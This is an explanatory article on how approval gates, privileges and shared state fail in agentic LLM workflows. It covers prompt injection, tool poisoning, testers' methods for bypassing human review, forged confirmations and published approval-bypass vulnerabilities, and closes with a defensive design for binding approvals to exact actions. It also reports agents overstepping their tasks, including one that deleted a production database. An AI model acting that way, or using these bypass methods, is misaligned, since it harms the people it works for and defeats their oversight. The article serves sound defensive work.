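# Approval bypass, privilege escalation and race conditions in agentic LLM workflows

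## How an agentic workflow acts, and where approvals, privileges and shared state come in

In an agentic workflow, a language model acts through software tools. It can read a mailbox, change a file, send a message or move money. The model itself produces only text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, builds the text that the model reads, checks the model's tool calls, and carries them out. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. An agent here is a language model that chooses and issues tool calls in a loop to complete a task. An effect is a change outside the model, such as a payment, a sent message or a written file.

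Three controls are common in agentic workflows. A person approves consequential actions, each component has limited privileges, and shared data is correct when the workflow acts on it, though this last condition is easy to leave unstated. Banks and operating systems had all three controls long before language models. An agent, however, chooses its next action based on text, some of it written by strangers, and may take dozens of actions in a row with nobody watching.

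### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a company runs a payments agent. The agent reads suppliers' emailed invoices, prepares a transfer, asks a manager for approval, and pays from an account that holds 1,000 units. Other company agents draw on the same account. An invoice for 700 units arrives.

The harness first builds the context, which is everything the model will read on this turn: the company's standing instructions, the task, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier calls, now including the text of the invoice. The model then proposes a call to the payment tool, with a payee, an amount and an account as arguments, but no money has moved yet.

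The harness passes the proposed call to a policy, a set of rules in ordinary code that can allow the call, block it, or ask a person. The policy might allow reading another email and block a transfer above some ceiling. A payment of 700 units falls under "ask", so the workflow stops at an approval gate, where it must wait until an authorised reviewer accepts or rejects the action. The harness stores the manager's decision in an approval record, with what she approved, for whom and until when. If she accepts, the harness runs the tool with a credential, a secret key or token that identifies the caller to the bank. The harness adds the bank's reply to the context as text, the model reads it, and the next turn begins. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) similarly describes agents as choosing tools as they go and using earlier outputs to guide later actions.

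The model can only propose actions, so a rule in the harness holds whatever the model writes. A standing instruction such as "always ask the manager before paying" is much weaker, because it only makes the model likely to request approval. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), a post on a year of attacks that the company's own testers staged against deployed agents, lists manipulation of this "probabilistic invocation" among the ways they got past human review. Microsoft's remedy is deterministic invocation, in which the same kind of call triggers the gate every time.

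The loop also takes time. The manager may answer in two minutes or in a few hours, and the account can change before she does.

### Three ways for the payment to go wrong

In the first failure, the agent pays without a valid approval. The payment system may offer a second tool that also moves money but has no approval rule, so calling it doesn't trigger the gate. Or the manager may approve 700 units to one supplier, and the payee may change before the harness runs the call. In that case, the approval lacks binding, the property that an approval can release only the action that was reviewed. The workflow is missing a use-time check, which compares the current action with its approval record immediately before execution.

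In the second case, a warehouse employee who has no authority to order payments asks the agent to make one. The agent holds a credential that permits payments. The bank checks the credential, finds it valid and pays, but nobody checks whether the employee had the authority to order the payment. This is privilege escalation, an action that exceeds the authority meant for the task or for the person who requested it.

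The third failure, a race condition, can happen even when every request is proper. A race condition is a fault whose outcome depends on the order or timing of operations on the same state. While the payments agent prepares its payment of 700 units, a refunds agent prepares to pay 600 units from the same account. Both read a balance of 1,000, which is enough for either payment alone, and both pay, so the account pays out 1,300 units. This can happen because each agent checks the balance and withdraws the money in separate steps, which allows another withdrawal between them.

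Proper approvals and privileges would not have prevented the double spending. A manager may have approved both transfers, and each agent may have had exactly the permissions its work required.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads data containing text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. For the payments agent, the obvious place for such text is an invoice, since anyone with the company's address can send one.

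*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) is a preprint that surveys 39 papers on the boundary between agents and the machines they run on. It attributes the weakness to a lack of separation in the model's context, where the model processes a user's instruction, a web page and a tool's output as the same kind of token (a unit of text). The harness can label the invoice as untrusted, but the model may still follow instructions in it.

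Microsoft's testers found that injection through outside content was the most reliable entry point. They often combined it with memory poisoning, in which the injected text gets the agent to store a false fact or instruction that continues to affect later sessions. The post gives frequencies only in words ("high", "very high"), without counts or a list of the systems tested, so at best it supports a ranking.

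Injection changes what the model proposes, but later checks determine whether a payment goes through. Rashidi points out that an attacker who controls the model gains nothing if the execution layer refuses the action, and that even a well-behaved model can do damage if nothing constrains it.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

The failure with the warehouse employee is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler's permission was sufficient, so the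 operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds none of them good. The compiler could not refuse files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them. It also could not refuse everything in its home directory, because some users might have legitimate access there. A special rule for the billing file would leave the other sensitive files unprotected. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written, and Hardy says it became wrong when the compiler received its extra permission.

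Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which to use for a given write. A confused deputy is a component in this position that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise their holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics file. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

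Like Hardy's compiler, the payments agent draws authority from both its own access to the account and whatever the person asking is entitled to order. It is arguably a worse deputy than the compiler, which wrote files at fixed places in its code that an engineer could have found and inspected. A model may propose a payment at any turn, for reasons taken from an email. Microsoft also compares multi-agent workflows to the confused deputy, and notes that natural language now causes the confusion that system calls once did.

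The usual first defense is least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of risks by the software-security community OWASP, divides the opposite problem into excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The payments agent would have too much functionality if its mail tool could also delete messages, too many permissions if its bank credential also gave access to the payroll account, and too much autonomy if it could pay large sums without the manager. Limiting an agent's tools does not by itself limit the credentials those tools use. *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*, a post by the login-software vendor Auth0, describes an agent restricted to a calendar tool that authenticates with the user's full Google token, which leaves the rest of the account exposed.

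Least privilege reduces the damage a confused deputy can do but does not prevent the confusion. If Tymshare had limited the compiler's licence to the statistics file, the billing file would have survived, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics file by naming it. Similarly, the payments agent needs the authority to pay in order to do its job, and the warehouse employee borrows that same authority.

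### Stale checks and the Model Context Protocol

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault occurs when a system checks a fact, the fact changes, and the system then acts as if it hadn't. *Mind the Gap*, a study of the problem in agents, gives a file and a reply from an outside service as examples of such facts (abstract quoted in Schneier, 2025, *Time-of-Check Time-of-Use Attacks Against LLMs*). The payments agent relies on the balance, the supplier's bank details and the manager's authority to approve. An attacker may change one of these deliberately after it is checked, or a colleague may change one during routine work.

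Rashidi sees the same defect, authorisation that is checked once and then trusted forever, in places that the literature treats separately. For example, a permission granted for one subtask may outlast it, and a web page may change after an agent makes its plan but before it clicks. He also gives an example about how agents get their tools.

Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which standardises how an agent discovers and calls external tools. Microsoft calls MCP the de facto standard. A separate program, the MCP server, offers the tools and describes each one in natural language, and the harness places those descriptions in the context. The payments agent might reach its mailbox through one server and the bank through another.

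The model reads each tool's description, so a malicious description can work as a prompt injection before the agent opens any email. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. A study that Rashidi summarises examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them and conventional vulnerabilities in 7.2%. Timing is also a problem, because a client that inspects a description when it first connects and trusts the tool on every later call can miss changes made after that check. Microsoft advises operators to pin the version of every external tool definition, monitor it for changes, and treat the descriptions as code.

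### Attack, software fault, overreach

The same wrong payment can have three causes. An outside attacker may have steered the agent. The software may have a fault that appears under ordinary use, as with the two agents and the one balance. Or the model may have gone beyond its task without anyone prompting it to.

Sotiropoulos describes an attack similar to the payments agent example. An attacker plants a false entry in an assistant's memory, the assistant tells a finance operator that a supplier payment has passed its policy checks, and the operator approves a fraudulent transfer. The approval gate worked as designed, but the operator relied on false information.

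A single incident often involves both an attack and a software fault. Rashidi confirmed in the US government's vulnerability database that versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust it. This ordering fault became dangerous when the project was hostile. Anthropic has since patched it.

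The best figures on overreach in Rashidi's survey come from a benchmark of 500 scenarios, with about 7,500 runs across four agent products and six models. The benchmark counted harmless but unrequested actions during legitimate tasks. Claude Code's rate was 0.0% when the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do and 17.1% when researchers removed that statement. Rashidi suggests that the agent was matching a sentence about scope rather than working out the task's limits from the task itself. This result covers one product on one benchmark, and Rashidi reports it second-hand. Still, the agent had permission for all of these actions, so a permission check would not have stopped them. Sotiropoulos's slides describe a more serious case, in which a coding agent at the software company Replit invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database.

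OWASP defines excessive agency by the damaging action, regardless of what made the model malfunction. That definition is a sensible basis for designing an approval gate, which has to stop an unapproved payment whatever caused it. The cause matters more in testing and investigation. A filter that searches incoming email for hostile instructions will not detect a race condition between two uncompromised agents, and a test suite made up only of attacks will miss an agent that exceeds its authority without being attacked.

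### The names that OWASP and Microsoft use

OWASP (2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 practitioners and researchers. Microsoft's taxonomy dates from April 2025, and version 2.0, which added seven categories, from June 2026. The nearest entries for the three payment failures are these:

| Failure | OWASP | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
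| Payment without a valid approval | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), where the reviewer is deceived | Human-in-the-loop bypass |
| Requester borrows the agent's authority | Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) | Inter-agent trust escalation, where the request comes through another agent |
| Two agents spend the same money | No entry of its own | None among the seven categories added in 2026 |

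OWASP's (2025) post on the list describes ASI09 as confident, polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions, which doesn't cover the payment that never reached a reviewer. Microsoft's "human-in-the-loop bypass" is broader. It was already in the 2025 version, and the company's testers exploited it more consistently than any other failure mode. Besides manipulating probabilistic invocation, they wore reviewers down with repeated requests and split a harmful action into steps, none of which clearly called for review.

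ASI03 covers inherited credentials and chains of delegated roles, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. Microsoft's own category of inter-agent trust escalation is narrower. It covers cases where a compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions and the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work, does not verify the claim.

Auth0 places time-of-check faults under ASI03 as well, which makes sense when the stale fact is a permission but less sense when it is a balance. Security teams wrote both classifications and organised them mostly around adversaries, so an auditor who works through either list entry by entry could finish without considering what happens when two non-malicious agents read the same 1,000 units.

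## Finding every path to a consequential action

An auditor can close that gap by starting from effects instead of attacks. The auditor lists the effects, ranks them, and traces every route to the ones near the top. An auditor who traces every way money can leave the account, for example, will find both the payments agent and the refunds agent, whether or not either is hostile, and will see which routes pass through an approval gate.

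### Listing and ranking the effects

Each entry should be a change in the world rather than a tool. "Pay a supplier" is one entry even if four tools can do it, and one general-purpose tool may belong under many entries. The extreme case is a shell tool, which runs operating-system commands and can do whatever its account on the machine can do. Filtering those commands offers limited protection. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33900* (2026) reproduces an advisory for PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building agents, whose two filters mostly blocked characters used to join or redirect commands, so a single destructive command got through. The advisory recommends a list of permitted programs instead, but its sample list includes Python, which can also delete files.

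For the payments agent, the effects include sending a transfer, changing a supplier's saved bank details, sending an email and writing to the agent's memory. They also include accepting a pending payment and editing the rules that decide which payments need approval, which are easy to miss because no money moves. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40149* (2026), PraisonAI's gateway let callers add tools to the list of those that run without approval, and by default callers did not have to log in. (A CVE number identifies a publicly catalogued software vulnerability.) An attacker who could reach the gateway could therefore bypass approval without deceiving a reviewer.

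The ranking depends on how far someone can reverse the effect and how much damage it does if they can't. A clerk can restore a supplier's old bank details in a minute, but if nobody notices the change for a month, a month of payments goes to the wrong account. It makes sense to rank each effect by the damage it could do before anyone would notice.

A threshold on the amount covers only part of this. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, a documentation page for its Agent Development Kit (ADK), shows developers how to make a reimbursement tool require confirmation only for amounts above 1,000. Under that rule, the invoice for 700 units would go through without confirmation, although 700 units sent to the wrong account are as hard to recover as 1,100.

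### Tracing the routes backwards

The auditor works backwards from each highly ranked effect, finding the code that performs it and the credential that code uses, then everything that can call the code, then everyone who can reach those callers. Working forwards from the chat window mostly finds the routes the designers intended.

Some routes are other ways to reach the same agent, such as a command-line client, a Slack channel, or an API (an interface that other software calls). Others skip the model. A harness may treat certain chat messages as commands and act on them without showing them to the model. Application code can also run a tool itself. Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents, lets developers call a tool directly by name and choose whether the call appears in the agent's message history. A direct call may therefore leave nothing in the conversation logs, so the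 auditor has to search the code for it.

Resumed sessions need separate attention. When a workflow pauses for the manager, the harness may save the conversation and reload it once she answers. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* advises treating a loaded snapshot as untrusted if it comes from a source the application does not control. The agent trusts everything in the history, including any tool calls and tool results.

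ADK can also receive the manager's answer in several ways. A reviewer can use a dialog box or the command line, the developer can relay the question through email or chat, and software can answer through the API. For each route, the auditor should record whose answer the harness accepts and how it establishes who sent it. In the TypeScript version of Google's sample code, a reimbursement tool reports any confirmed amount above 1,000 as approved by a manager, but the sample doesn't check that the person who confirmed it was a manager. Developers who copy the sample have to add that check.

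PraisonAI shipped a weaker approval check for Discord. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8579-rgg5-ph2m* (2026), the software approved a pending dangerous call when any later message in the channel read like a yes. The message did not have to be a reply to the request, and anyone who could post in the channel could send it.

For the payments agent, the finished inventory of routes to a bank transfer might look like this:

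| Route to a transfer | Where the gate sits | Who may accept |
|---|---|---|
| An employee asks in the web chat, and the agent calls the payment tool | Harness | Manager |
| An invoice arrives by email, and the agent calls the payment tool | Harness | Manager |
| The purchasing system sends a request to the agent's API | Harness | Manager |
| A saved session resumes after an answer sent by chat command | Harness, before it resumes the call | Manager, identified by her chat account |
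| A month-end script calls the payment function directly | None | Nobody |

The script pays rent and other recurring bills. Its author reused the agent's payment function and bank credential for convenience, but the script bypasses the harness, so its payments aren't checked against the policy. The auditor finds the script by listing everything that holds the bank credential, since nothing in the agent's conversations would have revealed it.

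A script that pays a list of bills at the end of each month may have been harmless for years, while only its author could edit the list. If the payments agent can now write to the folder that holds the list, a hostile invoice could lead the agent to add a payee, and the script would pay that payee without the manager's approval.

### Four published faults and their missing checks

In 2026, vendors disclosed four faults that this kind of inventory is meant to find. In each product, the approval gate or the model's part in the loop worked on the usual path, but another path bypassed it.

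OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people control through a gateway, a program that accepts connections from chat windows and other clients. Each client has a token that sets its permissions. Sending messages requires one permission, and accepting or rejecting the agent's requests to run commands requires another. In versions before 2026.2.2, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD, 2026), a client with only the messaging permission could accept or reject those requests by chat command. The gateway checked for the approval permission when a client called the approval function directly, but it did not check the sender's permissions when a chat command reached the same function through an internal client with higher privileges. The command handler therefore used its own authority on behalf of a sender who had less, as Hardy's compiler did.

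The fault is tracked as CVE-2026-28473. In version 2026.2.2, the chat command requires the requesting client itself to hold the approval or administrator permission. GitHub's *GHSA-MQPW-46FH-299H* (2026) says the fault matters mainly where clients with different permissions share a gateway. A person who runs OpenClaw alone is usually less exposed. The advisory suggests that users who cannot upgrade turn off text commands and withhold messaging tokens from untrusted clients.

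That repair covered one route. At the end of March, GitLab's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq* (2026) recorded that approval commands typed in Discord ignored OpenClaw's configured list of approvers. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-wv26-j37q-2g7p* (2026) recorded that on Slack, a person authorised to approve only commands could also approve plugin actions. All three faults, disclosed within five months, concern who may answer a request. An inventory with a row for each way of answering would have prompted someone to check who was allowed to use it.

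Administrators of PraisonAI could set the approval mode to manual to require a person to approve each command, but two modules of its web interface loaded that setting and then overwrote it with automatic approval. GitLab's *GHSA-qwgj-rrpj-75xm* (2026) describes how any logged-in user could then have the agent run a shell command on the server without an approval prompt. The fault affects all versions before 4.5.128, which fixes it, and received an entry in June, NVD's *CVE-2026-56075 Detail* (2026).

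The modules did not check that the mode in force was the one the administrator had chosen. An administrator who inspected the configuration would have seen "manual" and reasonably concluded that the gate was on. Only a test command sent through the web interface would have shown that it was off there, so the inventory should record how each route behaves when someone tries it. The fix suggested in the advisory that Positive Technologies reproduced is to delete the override, but this keeps automatic approval as the default, so an administrator who sets nothing still has no gate.

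When a workflow in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) pauses for confirmation, the answer comes back as an event in the session history. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an attacker who could alter that history or insert events into it could forge a confirmation and make a tool run. The framework did not check whether the tool belonged to the agent, whether it required confirmation, or whether the confirmed arguments matched those in the original tool call.

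Without the check on whether a tool required confirmation, a forged confirmation could run a tool for which no confirmation had been requested. The confirmation feature had become another way to trigger actions, including ones it was never meant to guard. The missing comparison of arguments is a failure of binding.

Lutra Security's *Google-ADK Continuation Forgery* (2026), a copy of the public record, lists versions below 2.5.0 as affected. The record identifies the product only as "Google-ADK", but Google numbers the Python, TypeScript and Go editions separately, so teams using TypeScript or Go should confirm which release contains the fix. Google rates the fault 9.3 out of 10, and NVD has not published its own assessment. A workflow's exposure depended heavily on who could write to its session history.

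Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness as a service. Before July 31, 2026, a caller could include its own tool request in a message, and the harness could execute it even though the model had proposed nothing. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), this also bypassed the security controls associated with calling the model. The harness was not checking whether the model or the caller had written the request.

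The caller had to be logged in and could reach only the tools that the customer had configured for that harness. AWS fixed the service on its own servers, which now reject such requests before they reach the loop, so customers have nothing to install. The Strands Agents developers document the same behaviour in the Python version, where a tool call placed as the most recent message runs without a model call first. They leave it to applications built directly on Strands Agents to keep untrusted content out of that position.

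Even after the repair, a legitimate caller may still be able to do more than they should. Anyone who passes the login check can use the tools configured on an AgentCore harness, and AWS leaves it to the customer to decide which callers may do what. If the payments company gave its warehouse staff access to the agent's API, it would have to add its own check on who may order payments.

### Where the gate should sit

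A gate can sit in the prompt, the interface, the harness or the tool server (the program that carries out the action). A company can use several at once, but they differ a good deal in what they can stop.

An approval rule in the prompt makes the model likely to request approval but doesn't guarantee it. In Google's TypeScript sample, the limit of 1,000 appears in both the finance assistant's instructions and the tool's code. The code holds the payment back, and the instructions help the model explain to the user why it is waiting.

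The interface is a poor place to enforce the reviewer's decision, because every interface then needs its own copy of the gate. In PraisonAI, one copy went wrong while the central setting looked correct. A gate that exists only in the web chat also would not affect a purchasing system that calls the agent's API. The interface is still a natural place to display the request and collect the decision.

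The harness is a better position because it has the proposed call with its exact arguments, the requester's identity, and the conversation that led to the call. One rule there can cover every client that goes through it, but not calls that bypass it, which is why it missed the month-end script. The harness can also treat a record of an event as proof that the event happened. In both the ADK and AgentCore faults, software at this layer accepted an entry in a message or session history as evidence that a reviewer had agreed or that the model had proposed something.

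A gate at the tool server checks every call, wherever it started, but that isn't sufficient if the caller can turn the gate off. Strands Agents distributes a shell tool with a built-in prompt that asks for the operator's consent before running a command. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), versions before 0.8.0 let the model set an argument that made the tool run without consent. Text in a document that the agent read could lead the model to set it. Version 0.8.0 fixes this. More generally, whether a gate applies should depend on configuration that neither the model nor the caller can write.

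The tool server also has less information than the harness. It receives a payee, an amount and an account, which don't show whether the manager has agreed, so it needs access to the approval record. The harness can still control when to request approval, and the interface can still show the manager the request, but the tool server should look up her decision before it pays.

This arrangement protects against mistakes in the inventory, because every route to the effect passes through the last component before it, including routes that nobody has found. An earlier gate stops only the routes that pass through it, so the auditor has to find all the others. Suppose the company keeps the bank credential only in a small payment service, which checks for an approval record before each transfer. If the auditor missed the script, the service refuses the script's first transfer and somebody investigates.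 If the only gate were in the harness, the transfer would go through and the company might never learn that the route exists.

This works only if the credential moves from the script to the payment service. If the script keeps a copy, it can still call the bank directly, and the payment service is no longer the last component on that route. Similarly, if an outside supplier wrote a tool server that the company cannot change, the company can put its own gateway in front of the server and let only the gateway hold the credential. AWS offers a gateway like this, whose rules can depend on the user's role and the call's arguments, and recommends running new rules in log-only mode before enforcing them. Rules in that mode block nothing, so the inventory should list the route as having no gate until they are enforced.

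The last component should also refuse the action when it finds no approval decision. A decision may be missing because a caller bypassed the gate, because the approval store is down, or because nobody configured the rule, and the payment service often has no way to distinguish these cases. Two of PraisonAI's defaults treated a missing value as permission. An unset approval mode meant automatic approval, and an unset login token left the list of exempt tools open to anyone.

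Refusing unapproved transfers also blocks legitimate ones. At the first month-end after the change, the rent goes unpaid until the manager approves it, and an outage of the approval store stops every supplier payment. For transfers, wrongly refusing is usually better than wrongly allowing, because the company can send a late payment the next day but may never recover a wrong one. The reverse is true for moving an invoice between folders, where a log entry is probably enough. The ranking of effects lets the company decide separately for each effect. Without it, people tend either to gate everything or to switch the gate off when it becomes a nuisance.

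Even a strict lookup can release the wrong payment if it confirms only that someone once gave approval. PraisonAI also stored approvals by tool name alone, according to GitLab's *GHSA-ffp3-3562-8cv3* (2026), so a user who accepted one harmless command in effect accepted every later one in the same session. The payment service needs a record of which payment the manager approved.

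## Tying an approval to the exact action that runs

In *Loopjacking*, Kumar (2026) states an invariant for matching approvals to actions. An approval may release an operation only if the complete operation, when it runs, is materially the same as the one the reviewer approved, and the decision is still valid for the current person, task and scope. A difference is material if it changes the operation's effect, as a new payee or amount would. An extra space in the request usually isn't material.

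The requirement to tie an approval to an exact action predates agents. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) traces it to European payment rules, under which the code that confirms a remote payment works only for a specific amount and payee.

An approval can break the rule in two ways. The manager may have seen only part of the action. Her screen shows 20 units going to a supplier, for example, but the stored call contains a second payee that the screen leaves out. Or she may have seen the whole action and approved it correctly, and then someone changed the amount from 20 units to 2,000 before the harness ran the call. Looking for changes after the approval would catch the altered amount but not the hidden payee, which was in the call all along. (A dialog can also show every field and still mislead its reader, but that is a problem of presentation.)

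### Kumar's tests of four products

Kumar, an independent security researcher, calls both failures "loopjacking" when a product uses a real decision about one action to release a materially different one. Kumar tested released versions of four products, chosen to cover both failures and to include one that Kumar expected to pass.

In the payment tests, a requester who could ask for a transfer but not approve it got approval for 20 units to a known vendor. The substitute was a transfer of 2,000 units to a destination the attacker had picked. The payment tool only wrote the arguments it received to a ledger, so no money moved and Kumar could see what had run. For OpenClaw, which runs commands, the substitute created a harmless marker file.

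Kumar counted a substitution only if several controls also gave the expected results. The unchanged action had to run after approval, and the requester had to be unable to run the substitute without approval. A fixed version, a safe setting or an experimental repair also had to block the substitute while letting the original through. Kumar excluded Agno 2.5.5 because it ran the 2,000-unit payment without any approval, so there was no approval to misuse. The forged confirmations in Google's ADK also fall outside the definition because no reviewer had made a decision.

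| Product and versions | What it compared | What it failed to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agno AgentOS, seven versions from 2.5.6 to 3.0.9 | Call identifier, and whether the run still had an approval pending | The arguments | Substitute ran in 5 of 5 trials on each version |
| LangGraph Agent Server, 12 versions from 0.7.5 to 0.14.0 | Permissions of the person resuming the run | The action on display and the current call with the same identifier | Substitute ran on all 12, under one authorisation policy |
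| OpenClaw 2026.2.23 | The command text inside a shell wrapper | The wrapper's other arguments | Substitute ran in 3 of 3 trials |
| OpenClaw 2026.2.24 | The full argument list | Nothing relevant to this test | Rejected in 3 of 3 trials |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.22.0 and 0.22.2 | The stored record of the exact call, arguments included | Nothing relevant to this test | Rejected in 3 of 3 trials on each version |

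Agno is a framework for building agents, and AgentOS is its server. AgentOS stored an approval record with the correct tool and arguments for a 20-unit payment, and the administrator approved it. When the run continued, however, AgentOS took the arguments from the requester instead of the record, and a 2,000-unit payment ran. The record still showed 20 units, so AgentOS could have compared the requester's arguments with the approved ones. Kumar wrote an experimental wrapper that made this comparison, and it blocked the substituted arguments and allowed the original ones.

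Kumar knew of no fixed Agno release as of September 10, 2026. In October, Kodathala and colleagues reported the same substitution on 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, the latest release they tested. Upgrading to 3.1.3 doesn't help, so a company that uses AgentOS for payments needs to make the comparison in its own payment service.

LangGraph Agent Server keeps the state of each run in a thread. Kumar's authorisation policy let the requester edit a pending thread but not resume it or make a payment. The requester changed the payment while the thread was pending. When the approver's answer arrived, the server rebuilt the call from the thread's current contents and made the changed payment with the approver's permissions. Under a policy that denied the edit, the original payment ran. Kumar tested only the version that keeps threads in memory, because the version with a Postgres database needed a licence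 key.

The policy determined who could change the payment, but the product didn't compare the approved arguments with the ones it ran. Kodathala and colleagues found that LangGraph 1.2.15 runs whatever arguments are in the thread when the run resumes. An operator who relies on a strict policy should therefore recheck that policy whenever someone gains write access to threads.

OpenClaw's fault occurred before the approval decision, in what it showed the approver. A shell wrapper is a command that starts a shell and passes it another command, sometimes with extra arguments that determine what the inner command does. OpenClaw displayed only the inner command but ran the full argument list. GitHub's *GHSA-6RCP-VXWF-3MFP* (2026) lists all versions up to 2026.2.23 as affected. Version 2026.2.24 checks the full argument list and refuses to run a command whose displayed text is incomplete.

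Even after the February fix, versions before 2026.3.11 still displayed text extracted from a wrapper instead of the arguments that would run, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-32971* (2026). GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which OpenClaw identified an approved command by its display text. The display text dropped spaces around each argument but the runtime kept them, so a space at the end of a program's name could make a different program run. It is safer to bind the approval to the structured arguments and generate the display from them. Kumar's check of the release history suggests that GitLab's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698* (2026), which appeared in July, repeats the February fault rather than describing a new one.

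The OpenAI Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, passed Kumar's test. Kumar saved a paused run and changed the arguments in the saved copy, but kept the call identifier and the original approval record. The SDK restored the run but raised an error on resuming, and no payment reached the ledger. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the feature, says that an approval for a single call applies to one call identifier. The identifier hadn't changed here, so the tested versions must check something else as well. The result doesn't cover the SDK's option to approve every call to a tool for the rest of the run, or an attacker who can rewrite all of the trusted fields in the saved state.

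Kumar's four products are not a random sample, so they can't show how common the fault is. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten products, which they also chose themselves. They could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms, of which three passed, one partly passed and four failed. The OpenAI SDK passed again, in version 0.23.1. Pydantic AI failed because it ran the arguments in a message history that the caller supplied, and CrewAI failed because one piece of approval code could change arguments that an earlier piece had approved. The audit covers each product's documented approval feature, and a careful developer can add the missing checks.

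One researcher ran all of Kumar's experiments, and nobody had independently reproduced them when the paper came out, though the later Agno result partly makes up for this. Deterministic stand-ins replaced the language models, and a script played the approver after checking what the product displayed. This setup is a reasonable way to test whether software compares two sets of arguments, but it doesn't measure how often a real agent would change a pending payment or how often a real manager would notice something wrong.

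### An approval record for 20 units

Suppose a purchasing clerk asks the payments agent to pay a supplier 20 units, and the company's policy requires approval. Kumar lists the minimum contents of an approval record, and for this payment they could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Approval identifier | A-301 |
| Call identifier | call-17 |
| Action | Bank transfer |
| From | Operating account |
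| To | Supplier's account number |
| Amount | 20 units, stored as a whole number with its currency |
| Requester | The purchasing clerk, through the payments agent |
| Task | Invoice 882 |
| Digest | Calculated from the action, accounts, amount, requester and task |
| Approver | The manager, under the payments policy in force at 10:05 |
| Created and expires | 10:00 and 10:30 |
| One-time value (nonce) | A random value that no other approval shares |
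| Status | Accepted, unused |

The harness first puts the payment into canonical form, a fixed way of writing the same data so that it always produces the same bytes. Without this step, two programs could list the fields in a different order and appear to disagree about an identical payment. RFC 8785, a published standard, defines such a form for JSON, the text format that most tool calls use. A hash function such as SHA-256 then turns the canonical form into a digest, a short value that in practice changes if any of the input changes:

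digest = SHA-256(canonical form of action, accounts, amount, currency, requester and task)

The manager's screen should be generated from the same fields as the digest. If a field affects the payment but isn't in the record, she can't review it and the service can't compare it. The design by Kodathala and colleagues gives each tool a closed list of permitted arguments and refuses any call that contains others, so it would refuse a call that added an unexpected second payee.

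The harness also has to look up details such as the supplier's account number before it calculates the digest. If the record contains only the supplier's name, someone could change the saved bank details after the approval, and the name would still match. With the account number in the record, the payment service can compare it with the current number just before paying and detect the change.

Digests can also differ when two programs format the same number differently. Kodathala and colleagues found that the digest-checking approval design in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit correctly refused an action that had changed after approval. But it writes decimal numbers as Python does, so three of five sample numbers would have produced a different digest in a program that followed RFC 8785. The mismatch blocks valid actions but doesn't let invalid ones through. Storing money as a whole number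 of the smallest currency unit avoids the problem.

A digest alone does not protect the approval record, because anyone who can edit the record can put in a new payment and calculate a new digest. Neither the agent nor the clerk should therefore have write access to it. Kodathala and colleagues go further by having the approver's phone sign the digest together with the approval identifier and the nonce, so that an auditor can verify the approval without trusting the company's database. By their reading, none of the ten products they audited creates a record that an outsider could verify in this way.

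### The check just before payment

The use-time check belongs in the payment service, after every step that could alter the call. Adapted from Kumar's procedure, it works as follows:

1. Find the approval record. Refuse the payment if there is no record, if the manager rejected or withdrew the request, if the approval has expired, or if an earlier payment has already used it.
2. Confirm that the requester and the task match the record. The service should take the requester's identity from the login, since the agent could write any name into the call.
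3. Fill in defaults, look up the account number, calculate the digest of the complete payment, and compare it with the stored digest. If they differ, refuse the payment or ask the manager again.
4. Apply the current payment policy.
5. Mark the approval as used and release the payment in one indivisible step, then log both the approved payment and the one that ran.

Suppose the manager approves call-17 at 10:05. At 10:10 the service receives a call with the same identifier, but this one would send 2,000 units to a different account. The record exists, the approval has 20 minutes left, no payment has used it, and the requester and task match, so a service that checked only these things would pay. At step 3, however, this service calculates a digest from the new amount and account, finds that it differs from the stored digest, and refuses the call.

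The service must then either keep the original approval for the 20-unit payment or cancel it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a stricter design in which any change to the target, value or relevant state voids the approval. This is safer if the altered call suggests an attack. But it also lets anyone who can submit an altered call cancel a legitimate approval, so the manager may have to approve the same invoice repeatedly.

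Step 4 matters because an approval doesn't override every other rule. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, a person's approval only updates the system's state, and the system then evaluates the action again under its current policy. If the company suspends all payments to the supplier at 10:07, the service should refuse the 20-unit payment at 10:10 even though the digests match.

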